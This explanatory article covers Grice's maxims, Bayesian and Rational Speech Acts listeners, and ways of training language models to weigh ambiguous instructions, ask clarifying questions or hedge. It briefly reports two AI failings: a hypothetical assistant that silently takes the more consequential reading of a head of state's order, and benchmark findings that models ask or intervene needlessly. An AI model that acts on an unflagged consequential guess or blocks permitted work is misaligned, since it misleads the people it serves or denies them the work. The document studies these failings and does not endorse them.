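# Training language models to handle ambiguous instructions and unhelpful speakers

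## Speakers, listeners and Grice's maxims

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. Most of the models people use are then trained further to follow instructions. Such a model is a listener that has to answer or act on the words of a speaker, who may be a person or another model. Pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies how people work out what a speaker meant from the words used, has a long-standing theory of listeners, and research on language models borrows its vocabulary and some of its mathematics.

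A model that manages someone's files might receive the instruction "Clear out the old drafts." This has at least two possible meanings, since the owner may want the drafts deleted or archived. Archiving them by mistake is a nuisance, but deleting them by mistake may be irreversible. If the same sentence appears at both the top and bottom of a message, the owner may be insisting or may have pasted it twice by accident, and the model has to decide whether the second copy adds anything. The sentence might also come from a colleague who has never opened the folder and is guessing, in which case it is just as fluent but carries no information about what the owner wants. To handle ambiguity, repetition and uninformative speakers, the model has to consider how the speaker came to produce the words.

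Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare correspondence to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the action is preparatory or executive, because the difference is obvious to the speaker. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading without indicating that it made a choice. The ministry's own assistant reads the letter as a directive, and the minister mistakes the lack of hedging in the summary for urgency. Each step is an ordinary misreading, and nobody has an occasion to ask for clarification at any point.

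### The four maxims

Listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally say, partly by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The philosopher Grice described conversation as a cooperative effort in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) and grouped participants' expectations of each other under four headings, now known as Grice's maxims. He illustrated them with people helping each other in kitchens and garages.

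Under Quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for, just as a cook who needs sugar does not expect a helper to pass salt. Relation requires speakers to be relevant. A cook mixing ingredients has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. Under Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more, just as a mechanic who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. Manner covers how speakers put things. They should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. "Clear out the old drafts" breaks this maxim because "Delete the old drafts" is shorter and specifies what should happen to them.

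Grice did not give the maxims equal weight. He noted that a long-winded speaker is criticized less harshly than a liar, and he considered the view that the other maxims apply only once Quality is satisfied. He also had doubts about the second half of Quantity, since too much information might merely waste time, though hearers may wrongly assume that the excess has a point. The same worry applies to a model given a padded prompt. Grice also acknowledged that he had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and that they would need to be broadened to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which is what instructions do.

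### Flouting, in two senses

Speakers often break the maxims, and Grice distinguished four ways they do so. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, which may well mislead the listener. A speaker may opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed." A speaker may face a clash between maxims, as when someone who does not know which town a friend lives in says "somewhere in the South of France," since a more informative answer would go beyond the evidence. A speaker may also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the listener is meant to notice. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and the letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but does not want to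 write that down. Grice called a meaning conveyed indirectly like this an implicature.

A speaker can also flout a maxim by being ambiguous, but only if they intend the ambiguity and expect the hearer to notice it. Grice's example is the general who captured Sind and reported "Peccavi", Latin for "I have sinned", which sounds like "I have Sind". The owner of the folder did not notice that "clear out" has two readings, so they did not flout a maxim in this sense.

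Researchers who study language models use "flouting" more loosely. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) apply it to any message from a model that breaks a maxim, including accidental slips and omissions, and say they attribute no intent to the model. This lets experimenters count broken maxims without a theory of what a model intends. But a listener should look for a hidden message when a speaker flouts a maxim in Grice's sense, not when a prompt is vague or bloated by accident. In the accidental case, the listener would read in meanings that nobody intended.

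### Bayes' rule for a listener

Grice described the listener's reasoning in prose, and probability theory puts it in a form that allows calculation. Write w for a state of the world, here what the owner of the folder wants, and u for the utterance, the words that arrive. Before hearing anything, the listener gives each state a prior probability, P(w). The listener also needs P(u|w), the probability that the speaker would produce exactly these words if w were the true state. Bayes' rule combines the two:

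P(w|u) ∝ P(u|w) P(w)

After hearing a message, the listener gives each state a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that the speaker would send that message in that state. To get the probabilities themselves, the listener computes this product for every state and divides each by the total.

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the drafts archived and 0.3 to the owner wanting them deleted. An owner who wants deletion would say "clear out" six times in ten, and an owner who wants archiving would say it only two times in ten, because other phrases are more natural for archiving. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of hearing the phrase gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for deletion and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for archiving. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.32, gives about 0.56 for deletion and 0.44 for archiving.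 Deletion was the less likely reading and is now slightly more likely, but there is still plenty of doubt. Whether the model should then act on the more likely reading, do something acceptable under both or ask is a separate decision that depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

A colleague who has never seen the folder would say the same sentence with the same probability, for instance 0.4, whatever the owner wants. The products are then 0.12 for deletion and 0.28 for archiving, and dividing by their sum, 0.40, returns the model's prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In general, if P(u|w) equals the same constant c in every state, c multiplies every product and cancels in the division, so P(w|u) = P(w). The result doesn't depend on the size of c or on how confident the wording is. Repeating the sentence doesn't change it either, as long as the repeat is also equally likely in every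 state.

VanderHoeven and colleagues derive the same collapse for a speaker whose words do not depend on the private information the listener needs, and they classify it under Quality. That label can be slightly misleading. The message is uninformative because it is unrelated to what the listener needs to know, and falsehood alone does not have this effect. A listener who knows that a speaker reliably says the opposite of the truth can learn as much from that speaker as from an honest one.

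### The Rational Speech Acts model

The folder example used made-up values for P(u|w), but a real listener needs a source for them. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model derives them from an assumption close to Grice's, that speakers choose words for their effect on a listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model in three layers.

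At the bottom is a literal listener, who takes words at face value. This listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and keeps the prior proportions among the rest:

Literal(w|u) ∝ P(w) × (1 if u is true in w, otherwise 0)

Above it stands a speaker who knows the true state and picks words with that literal listener in mind. An utterance scores well if it would lead the literal listener to the right state, and loses points for its cost C(u), such as length or effort:

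Speaker(u|w) ∝ exp(α × [log Literal(w|u) − C(u)])

The number α controls how strictly the speaker goes for the best option. With a small α the speaker often settles for second best; with a very large one, almost never. At the top is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to that speaker, asking in effect why the speaker chose these words over others:

Pragmatic(w|u) ∝ P(w) × Speaker(u|w)

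The standard illustration is a reference game that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman modelled in 2012. There are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose all words take equal effort to say, α is 1, and the listener initially considers each object equally likely.

A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each of the two blue objects a probability of 0.5, while "circle" leaves only the blue circle. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", each with a 0.5 chance of being understood, and uses each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" takes the speaker's probabilities of saying it, 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, and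 normalizes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

| Word heard | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | blue square 0.5, blue circle 0.5 | blue square 0.6, blue circle 0.4 |
| "square" | blue square 0.5, green square 0.5 | blue square 0.6, green square 0.4 |
| "circle" | blue circle 1 | blue circle 1 |
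| "green" | green square 1 | green square 1 |

The shift from 0.5 to 0.6 is modest because this speaker is not very strict. With α at 4, the same calculation gives the blue square a probability of 0.89. A prior can also outweigh the inference. Suppose the pragmatic listener starts out thinking the circle is three times as likely to be the target as the blue square, while the literal listener the speaker imagines still considers all the objects equally likely. When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", ruling out the green square would by itself put the circle at 0.75. Reasoning about the speaker's choice of word lowers that to 0.67, so the circle is still the more likely target.

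Scontras and colleagues find three of Grice's maxims in the speaker's formula. When the literal listener considers all states equally likely beforehand, the formula splits into three factors, one for each maxim. The Quality factor is zero for any false utterance, the Quantity factor grows as the utterance fits fewer states, and the Manner factor shrinks as the utterance's cost rises. The basic model has no factor for Relation, which is a gap for anyone who wants to model speakers who say irrelevant things.

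More awkwardly, the result also depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the word "circle" is removed from the game, a speaker who means the blue circle can only say "blue". The pragmatic listener then compares 1/2 with 1 and switches to favoring the circle, with probability 2/3. Critics of Grice have long raised a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, since "all" would have been the stronger claim. "Several" would have been stronger too, yet hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". The reasoning works only if the listener knows which alternatives the speaker was considering, which is easy with a list of four words but not in ordinary English.

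Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a system that generates its own alternative sentences instead of needing a list of them. Its task was to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a person could pick it out. They trained one neural network to caption single scenes and another to act as a literal listener, both on ordinary captions. The speaker sampled candidate sentences from the captioner and chose the one most likely to lead the literal listener to the right scene. For example, if the target scene showed an owl in a hat in a tree and the other scene had no tree, the speaker needed to mention the tree. People chose the correct scene 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 66% with one candidate sentence to 83% with a hundred, so much of the benefit came from comparing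 alternatives. These results are good evidence that this kind of reasoning works with messy language, although the system was tested only as a speaker, with people as the listeners.

Unhelpful speakers may violate another assumption of the basic model, that the speaker knows the true state and wants the listener to know it too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a defendant about being in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." A listener who assumes the defendant is being cooperative will take this as a denial, which may be what the defendant wants.

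An ignorant speaker causes similar problems. If the speaker in the reference game picks one of the four words at random, "blue" has probability 1/4 whichever object is the target, so the listener should keep a probability of one third for each object. The literal listener and a pragmatic listener who assumes the speaker is informed would both still rule out the green square. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be informed or random ends up in between, with 0.47 for the blue square, 0.37 for the blue circle and 0.16 for the green square. A listener therefore needs some estimate of what kind of speaker is talking to decide how much weight to give the words.

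### How a model becomes a listener

Language models do not have these formulas built in, but experimenters can prompt them to interpret messages in different ways. In a block-building task, VanderHoeven and colleagues used one prompt that told the model to read each message "at face value" and another that led it through questions based on the maxims. Post-training, which is further training after the model has learned to predict text, is the more lasting way to change how it interprets messages.

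Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more likely relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this from the pairs alone, without a separate model to score responses. Reinforcement learning from a reward scores responses the model writes itself and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

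A fine-tuning example might match the instruction "Clear out the old drafts" with the reply "Delete them or archive them?" A preference pair might rank that reply above immediate deletion, and a reward might depend on whether the folder ended up as the owner wanted. Preference pairs can also be a by-product of a task. VanderHoeven and colleagues assembled 6,201 pairs by ranking the message that a listener acted on above another message from the same turn, and used them to train better speakers.

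## Weighing the readings and choosing what to do

In the folder example, the model's final probabilities were 0.56 for deletion and 0.44 for archiving. These are beliefs about what the owner wants, and the model still has to choose an action. The example was simpler than most real instructions because each reading of "clear out" settled exactly what the owner wanted. A reading often leaves some details open, so the listener has to combine its uncertainty about what the speaker meant with its uncertainty about those details.

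### Averaging over the readings

Suppose a builder hears "Put the red block next to the blue one" and the board has two blue blocks. The builder can work out how likely each position is by averaging over the readings:

P(w|u) = Σₖ P(w|reading k) × P(reading k|u)

As before, u is the utterance and w is a state of the world, here the place where the speaker wants the red block. P(reading k|u) is the probability that the speaker meant reading k, given the words, which the listener can get from Bayes' rule. P(w|reading k) is the probability the listener would give to w if it knew the speaker meant reading k. The listener multiplies the two for each reading and adds up the products, which is called marginalizing over the readings. This assumes that once the listener knows the reading, the exact words carry no further information about w.

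Suppose the speaker meant the left blue block with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The free places beside the left block are A and B, those beside the right block are B and C, and the two places are equally likely under each reading. Then A has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, C has 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and B has 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A builder who assumed the more likely reading would rate A and B equally and miss that B fits both readings.

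An ambiguous instruction often still removes much of the listener's doubt. Entropy measures doubt in bits, where one bit is the doubt between two equally likely answers. If the block could go in any of eight equally likely places, the builder starts with 3 bits of doubt. An instruction with two equally likely readings, each picking out a different place, leaves 1 bit, so it removes two thirds of the doubt.

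A message with several readings can reduce the listener's uncertainty about the goal, but it is not guaranteed to. VanderHoeven and colleagues give the averaging rule in an appendix, as part of their argument about which instructions a listener can act on, and at first conclude from it that such a message does not reduce uncertainty. They reason that the entropy after averaging is at least the weighted average of the entropies under the separate readings. That is true, but it is only a lower bound. With the eight places, the lower bound is 0 bits because each reading identifies a single place, the actual entropy is 1 bit, and the builder started with 3. The upper bound is the same weighted average plus the entropy of the readings' own probabilities, so not knowing which of two readings is right can add at most 1 bit, and four readings can add at most 2. At the end of the appendix, they correctly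 soften their conclusion, writing that unclear or badly measured messages do "not prohibit entropy reduction" but cannot guarantee it.

The folder example shows that a message can increase the model's doubt. Before the message, the two readings had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.88 bits of doubt. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0.44 and 0.56, which is 0.99 bits. The message was still informative, because it gave the model a good reason to doubt what it had assumed. A listener who updates correctly should still expect messages, on average, to reduce its doubt or leave it unchanged.

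Inexact wording can be more informative than exact wording. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who saw a crowd at a party and is sure only that it numbered between 40 and 100, with about 70 the most likely. Saying "between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out the speaker's best guess, while "between 60 and 80" is more useful but may be false. "Around 70" allows for 55 or 85 and conveys that 70 is more likely than either. The averaging rule gives the same result if the listener treats "around 70" as standing for one of several intervals centered on 70. Every interval contains 70, so 70 gets probability from all of them, while 85 gets it only from the widest. A listener that treated every imprecise instruction as defective would lose this information.

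### From belief to action

The same belief can call for different actions, depending on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a listener is told "Set out chairs for tonight's group" in a building where a choir of ten and a class of twenty both meet, and gives the choir a probability of 0.6. If only the exact number will do, the listener should set out ten chairs. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best number is the average, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. If a missing chair is three times as bad as a spare one, the listener should set out twenty, even though the speaker more likely meant the choir.

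Fourteen chairs is a sensible compromise only because a near miss is still useful there. Often a near miss is useless, as when a driver who is unsure whether "turn at the church" means left or right goes straight on. An action halfway between two readings may satisfy neither, so a useful hedge has to be acceptable under the readings themselves.

The general rule is to work out what each available action is worth on average and take the best:

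Value(action) = Σₖ P(reading k|u) × payoff(action, reading k)

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that infers a probability for each goal the person might have, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across those goals.

Suppose an administrator tells a model to "Remove the old logs." The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to this meaning the logs of finished test runs, and 0.3 to it meaning last year's access logs. Deleting the right set is worth 10. Deleting the wrong set is worth −50, because nobody can get it back. Archiving both sets is worth 6 under either reading, since nothing is lost but the administrator still has some tidying to do. Asking which set to delete leads to the right deletion, but interrupting the administrator lowers the value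 from 10 to 7.

Deleting the test logs has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8. Deleting the access logs has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−50) = −32. If doing nothing is worth 0, acting on the more likely reading is worse than doing nothing. The model should ask, or archive both sets if it cannot ask.

How sure would the model have to be before deleting without asking? If the likelier reading has probability p, deletion is worth 10p − 50(1 − p), or 60p − 50. This reaches 7 when p is 57/60, which is 0.95. In general, the break-even probability is

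(value of asking − value of a wrong pick) / (value of a right pick − value of a wrong pick)

The break-even point gets closer to 1 as the consequences of a mistake get worse. If a backup exists but is slow to restore, so that a wrong deletion is worth −5, the break-even point falls to 12/15, or 0.8. If the administrator will notice a mistake and can undo it easily, a wrong deletion might still be worth 5. The break-even point is then 0.4, and the model should go ahead without asking, because the more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5.

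| Circumstances | Delete the test logs | Archive both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is permanent | −8 | 6 | 7 |
| A slow backup exists | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
| The administrator can easily undo it | 8.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Deletion is permanent and an interruption costs 6 | −8 | 6 | 4 |

In the last row the administrator is asleep, or has already answered several questions that day, and archiving becomes the best choice. Asking is also worth less when the answer may be wrong. If the administrator misreads the question one time in twenty and the model deletes whatever the answer indicates, asking is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) − 3 = 4, which is again less than archiving. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

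*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) builds a simple version of this trade-off into a training reward. The assistant can give one answer, give several, or ask a clarifying question, and each question incurs a fixed penalty. Asking increases the expected reward when it raises expected accuracy by more than that penalty.

### Early neural listeners

The first neural systems to reason about the speaker dealt only with the belief half of the problem. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, trained a listener network to turn instructions into actions and a speaker network to turn actions into instructions. Given an instruction, the listener network proposed up to 40 candidate action sequences. The speaker network then scored each candidate by how likely a person who wanted those actions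 would have been to give that instruction. The system chose the candidate with the highest combined score:

P_speaker(instruction|actions)^λ × P_listener(actions|instruction)^(1−λ)

This resembles Bayes' rule, with the listener network's first guess in place of the prior. The weight λ, which the researchers tuned on separate data, sets how much the speaker's score counts.

In one of their examples, the instruction is to walk along a blue carpet "and you pass two objects." The listener network alone walked too far and ended at a sofa. Its route did pass two objects, so it was literally correct, but someone who wanted that route would probably have said "go to the sofa." The system with the speaker network stopped earlier, as the person had intended.

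The gains varied by task. For routes described in one sentence, accuracy at reaching the right place rose by 3.2 or 4.8 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters set the starting direction. For routes described in several sentences, it rose by 9.3 or 11.0 points, perhaps because an early misreading throws off every later step. In three other tasks, the gains were 2.3 points for mixing liquids in beakers, 1.8 for moving figures around and zero for rearranging shapes. Even the largest gain only raised accuracy from 13.5% to 24.5%, so the system still failed on about three quarters of those routes. With 20 networks in total, ten listeners and ten speakers did better than 20 listeners in every task where Fried and colleagues compared them, so the improvement did not come just from using more networks.

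The system always acted on its best candidate, even when the margin was narrow, and could not hedge or ask for clarification. It also relied on a speaker network that might not match how people talk. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids training a separate speaker model by having each agent infer which goal would have led it to give the same instruction. This works well only if the speaker talks much as the agent would.

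Neural listeners can also be very confident about messages that mean nothing. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained a speaker to describe one of three images so that a neural listener would pick it out. With a vocabulary of 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), the speaker succeeded 80% of the time with listeners not used in its training. With a vocabulary of about 51,000, it succeeded 94% of the time on new images with its own listener but only 36% with a new listener, barely better than guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it sent came from the vocabulary of shapes and colors, because it had learned to send gibberish that its own listener happened to interpret confidently.

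Wang and colleagues improved this by averaging the probabilities of up to 30 listeners, each trained from a different random start on different data. This resembles the averaging rule, but it averages over ways of interpreting language instead of readings of one sentence. The listeners gave similar predictions for ordinary descriptions and different ones for gibberish, so their average was suitably uncertain about gibberish. The share of the speaker's tokens that came from the proper vocabulary rose to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener, which needs less computation, did not help. The experiment was about training speakers, but it also means that a single listener's confidence is unreliable when a message is unlike anything in its training data.

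### One model in both roles

Later systems often use one large language model as both the speaker and the listener. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a robot's controller prompts a language model to role-play a person with a given goal, then measures how likely that person would be to say what the user said. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely than someone who wants noodles to say "I'd like something sweet." This doesn't require training a speaker network, because the language model has already learned broadly how people ask for things.

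*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to choose between programs. A language model writes ten candidate programs for a request and then, for each one, an instruction that a user who wanted that program might have given. The method compares the programs in pairs. For each program in a pair, it compares the program's probability under the user's actual instruction with its probability under the instruction written for the other program, and the program with the larger advantage wins. A program's final score combines its share of wins with its average log-probability under all the instructions.

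They use pairs because a direct RSA calculation runs into the problem of alternatives. Many of the generated instructions are paraphrases of one another, and each takes a share of the imagined speaker's probability. A speaker choosing between the user's instruction and one equally good alternative would pick the user's half the time. If the list contains four wordings of that alternative, the speaker would pick the user's only one time in five, even though the extra wordings add no new meaning.

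The pairwise method was the most accurate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In one of them it chose a correct program 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for multiplying the probabilities in the two directions, as Fried and colleagues did, and 49.5% for a random choice. The gains tended to be larger for smaller models, and all four models date from 2024, so a current model may gain less. The pairwise method was also slower. In one test it took 3.2 seconds per request, not counting the time to write the programs, while multiplying the probabilities took 0.4 seconds.

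Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also address how to choose what to do. When a question is ambiguous, their assistant, REVOIR, prompts a language model to propose five things the user might mean and to score how well each fits the conversation from 0 to 10, then uses the scores as weights. The assistant drafts an answer and several clarifying questions, simulates how a user with each intent would reply, and estimates how much the reply would improve its answer. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of answering now. When users can correct a bad answer, the value of answering includes what the assistant would learn from the correction.

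In a test with household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, a small model scored 0.49 out of 1 when it answered directly and at best 0.55 with REVOIR, which took between five and six questions per conversation. Few people would answer that many questions for such a small improvement. When users could correct answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while a version designed only to reduce its uncertainty scored 0.58 with 6.9.

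Language models played the users in these experiments, so the burden that questions would place on real people is still unknown. But the results support the distinction between belief and action, since reducing uncertainty for its own sake led to many questions that hardly improved the answers. More reasoning did not lead to better decisions about asking either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of ordinary agents, the agents mostly asked less, and their answers improved little or inconsistently.

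Other researchers use post-training to teach models to handle ambiguous requests. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train models to list the possible readings of a request with an answer to each. Others train models to ask for clarification.

### Readings the listener has not thought of

One objection to this approach is that nobody can list every reading of an ordinary sentence. A reading missing from the list has a weight of zero, and because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them, no later evidence can raise it.

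One response is to reserve some probability for readings the listener has not identified. The robot in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* does this by keeping an "Unspecified Goal" on its list next to the goals it has identified. Suppose the model with the logs reserves 5% for unidentified readings, and any deletion would be wrong under those readings. The likelier of the identified readings can then be at most 95% probable, the point at which deleting is exactly as good as asking. If the model reserves more than 5%, it will never delete permanently without asking first.

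The list also doesn't have to be complete, because only the readings that would change the action matter. Language models can handle many readings that they don't mention. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, studied models that answer questions by writing database queries. One question asked for "the average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models they tested averaged the daily prices, and only one also gave an answer using the second method.

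Across 204 such requests, the models returned both answers in only 15–58% of the cases where they could compute both. When a model missed a reading, it could still compute the answer 72–94% of the time if a separate request spelled that reading out. This does not quite answer the objection, since following a reading that someone has spelled out is easier than thinking of it. In a second experiment, which addresses the objection more directly, Xu and colleagues had a model first decide whether the request left a choice open and then answer each reading separately. Compared with giving a single answer, the share of ambiguous requests for which the model covered every reading rose by 29 to 63 percentage points, and its answers to clear requests were no less precise. In simulated conversations, this method also took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.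 The result does not carry over to irreversible actions such as deleting logs, because acting on both readings could delete logs the user wanted to keep.

A listener will still miss some readings because it lacks the necessary knowledge. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*. A model that knows of only one of the two films will not see that the question is ambiguous. Larger, more capable models tended to notice more of the possible answers, so the objection becomes less serious as models improve. But greater capability helps little with instructions that depend on private facts, such as which folders an office has.

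### Weights the listener cannot trust

Even with a good list of readings, the weights may be badly wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. It uses 539 clear questions and an ambiguous version of each, made by removing essential context so that no reading was more defensible than another. The ambiguity lowered the uncertainty estimates from every family of methods, when it should have raised them. The likely explanation is that a model settles on one reading, and the estimate then reflects only its confidence in the answer to that reading. If it settles on the same reading each time, asking it repeatedly will produce the same answer and make it look even more certain.

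For the model with the logs, overconfidence is the dangerous error. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model estimates 0.97, it will delete the test logs for an expected value of −8, when asking would have been worth 7. Underconfidence does much less harm. If the true probability is 0.99 and the model asks anyway, it gets 7 instead of 9.4. The weights only need to be accurate enough to put the model on the right side of the break-even point. Asking is the best choice for any probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a model that confuses 0.6 with 0.8 loses nothing.

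The source of the weights also matters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the language model state a score for each possible intent instead of using the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, because typos and text length can shift those probabilities without changing the meaning. This may be more robust, but nothing in the procedure ensures that a stated score of 7 out of 10 matches any real frequency.

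Training can supply some of that pressure. A model rewarded only for correct answers does best by guessing when it is unsure, and has no reason to admit doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore bases a training reward on a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives honest ones the best expected score. With squared error, for example, if an event has a true probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model can't control the second term, so it does best by stating q = p. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the combined reward for correctness and honest confidence as a remedy for guessing.

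*EarlyCommit* (2026) applies this kind of training directly to a listener. Its robot starts to act before the speaker has finished, so at each word it has to estimate which objects the speaker might still mean. The training examples give equal probability to every object that fits the words so far, and a proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching those probabilities. A second step, temperature fitting, divides the model's raw scores by a single number T to make its probabilities less extreme. On instructions that used unfamiliar words, the best T was 5.29, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.70 when there are two candidate objects. The need for such a large correction fits what Wang and colleagues found about overconfidence in unfamiliar messages. However, the robot's designers had a program that computed exactly which objects were still possible, and no such program exists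 for everyday instructions.

An assistant can sometimes decide what to do without weighting the readings. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) proposes that an assistant should act if some action is acceptable under every possibility. For instance, if a group has not decided between two priorities but the same apartment is best either way, the assistant can choose it without asking. If each possibility has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the assistant should ask. If no action satisfies the requirements at all, it should suggest changing one of them. The rule is cautious, because a far-fetched reading can block an action as easily as a likely one. Someone also still has to decide what counts as acceptable, which means considering the payoffs.

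When Li and colleagues tested models on this rule, the mistakes were mostly unnecessary interventions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision on 92.6% of 4,320 problems, but 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it could simply have acted. The same was true of 468 of the 551 errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These models asked or proposed changes too readily, whereas the ordinary agents that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked too little. However, the tasks were very different, and Li and colleagues' prompt explicitly offered asking as an option. Another test used pairs of similar problems in which only one required the model to intervene. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 77% of the pairs, and in 98% once the prompt spelled out what the response had to contain. So whether a model asks too much or too little depends partly on how the prompt describes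 the answer it should give.

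## Training a model to answer every plausible reading

A listener needs a list of possible readings before it can weigh them, but language models usually answer only one. Saparina and Lapata's method, IntentRL, trains a small model to list the readings with an answer for each. It builds on earlier datasets of ambiguous questions. AmbigQA (2020) pairs factual questions with several correct answers, and ASQA (2022) combines such answers into one long answer. IntentRL keeps them separate, so a user or another program can pick one.

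The experiments use three datasets that record more than one accepted answer to a question. Abg-CoQA contains questions asked about a passage partway through a conversation. One passage lists the successive rulers of Silesia. After learning when Bohemia ruled it, the questioner asks "What other state ruled it?", which could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or the ruler in the 14th century.

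Saparina and Lapata (2024) introduced *AMBROSIA*, a dataset of requests that a model answers by writing a database query in SQL. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the activities all gyms share or a separate list for each gym. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Other requests are vague, such as one for a job's "required experience" when the database records both minimum and preferred years. Saparina and Lapata built the databases so that consulting them does not settle which reading is right. AmbiQT uses more realistic databases, in which "How many singers do we have?" might refer to a table of artists or a table of performers.

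### From request to reward

The model receives the film request along with a description of the database. It is prompted to reason about possible readings and then list up to five, each with its own answer. It writes the entries one after another, so each new reading can depend on those already listed. An ideal list for this request has two entries, one query that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers.

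A program then compares the model's answers with the accepted ones. For database requests, it runs the queries and scores a pair 1 if the results agree and 0 if they do not. For conversational questions, the score is the overlap in words, from 0 to 1. The program pairs the model's answers with the accepted answers one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total score, so a repeated answer earns credit only once. If S is that total, the reward is:

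Several accepted answers: recall = S / (number of accepted answers)

One accepted answer: precision = S / (number of answers the model gave)

The model writes 16 outputs for each request, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the request's average more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the text of the readings, so the training data only has to include accepted answers. Such data is fairly easy to get, because people who label the same question often give different answers.

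Suppose a request has two accepted answers and the model gives three, of which two match. Recall is 2/2 = 1, the same as if the model had given only the two correct answers. An extra guess can raise recall but can't lower it, so a longer list is always the better choice under this metric, up to the limit of five answers.

Precision has the opposite effect. If only one answer is accepted, a list of three that includes it earns 1/3, while that answer alone earns 1. If the model's best guess is right with probability p and its second guess with a lower probability q, giving both earns (p + q)/2 on average, which is less than p. The model should therefore give a single answer whenever it is clear that only one is accepted.

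But the model has to infer which kind of request it has received. Suppose it finds two readings and assigns probability a to the dataset accepting both, and 1 − a to the dataset accepting only the one it rates more likely. Listing both earns an average score of a + (1 − a)/2, while giving only the more likely one earns a/2 + (1 − a), so listing both is better when a is above 1/2.

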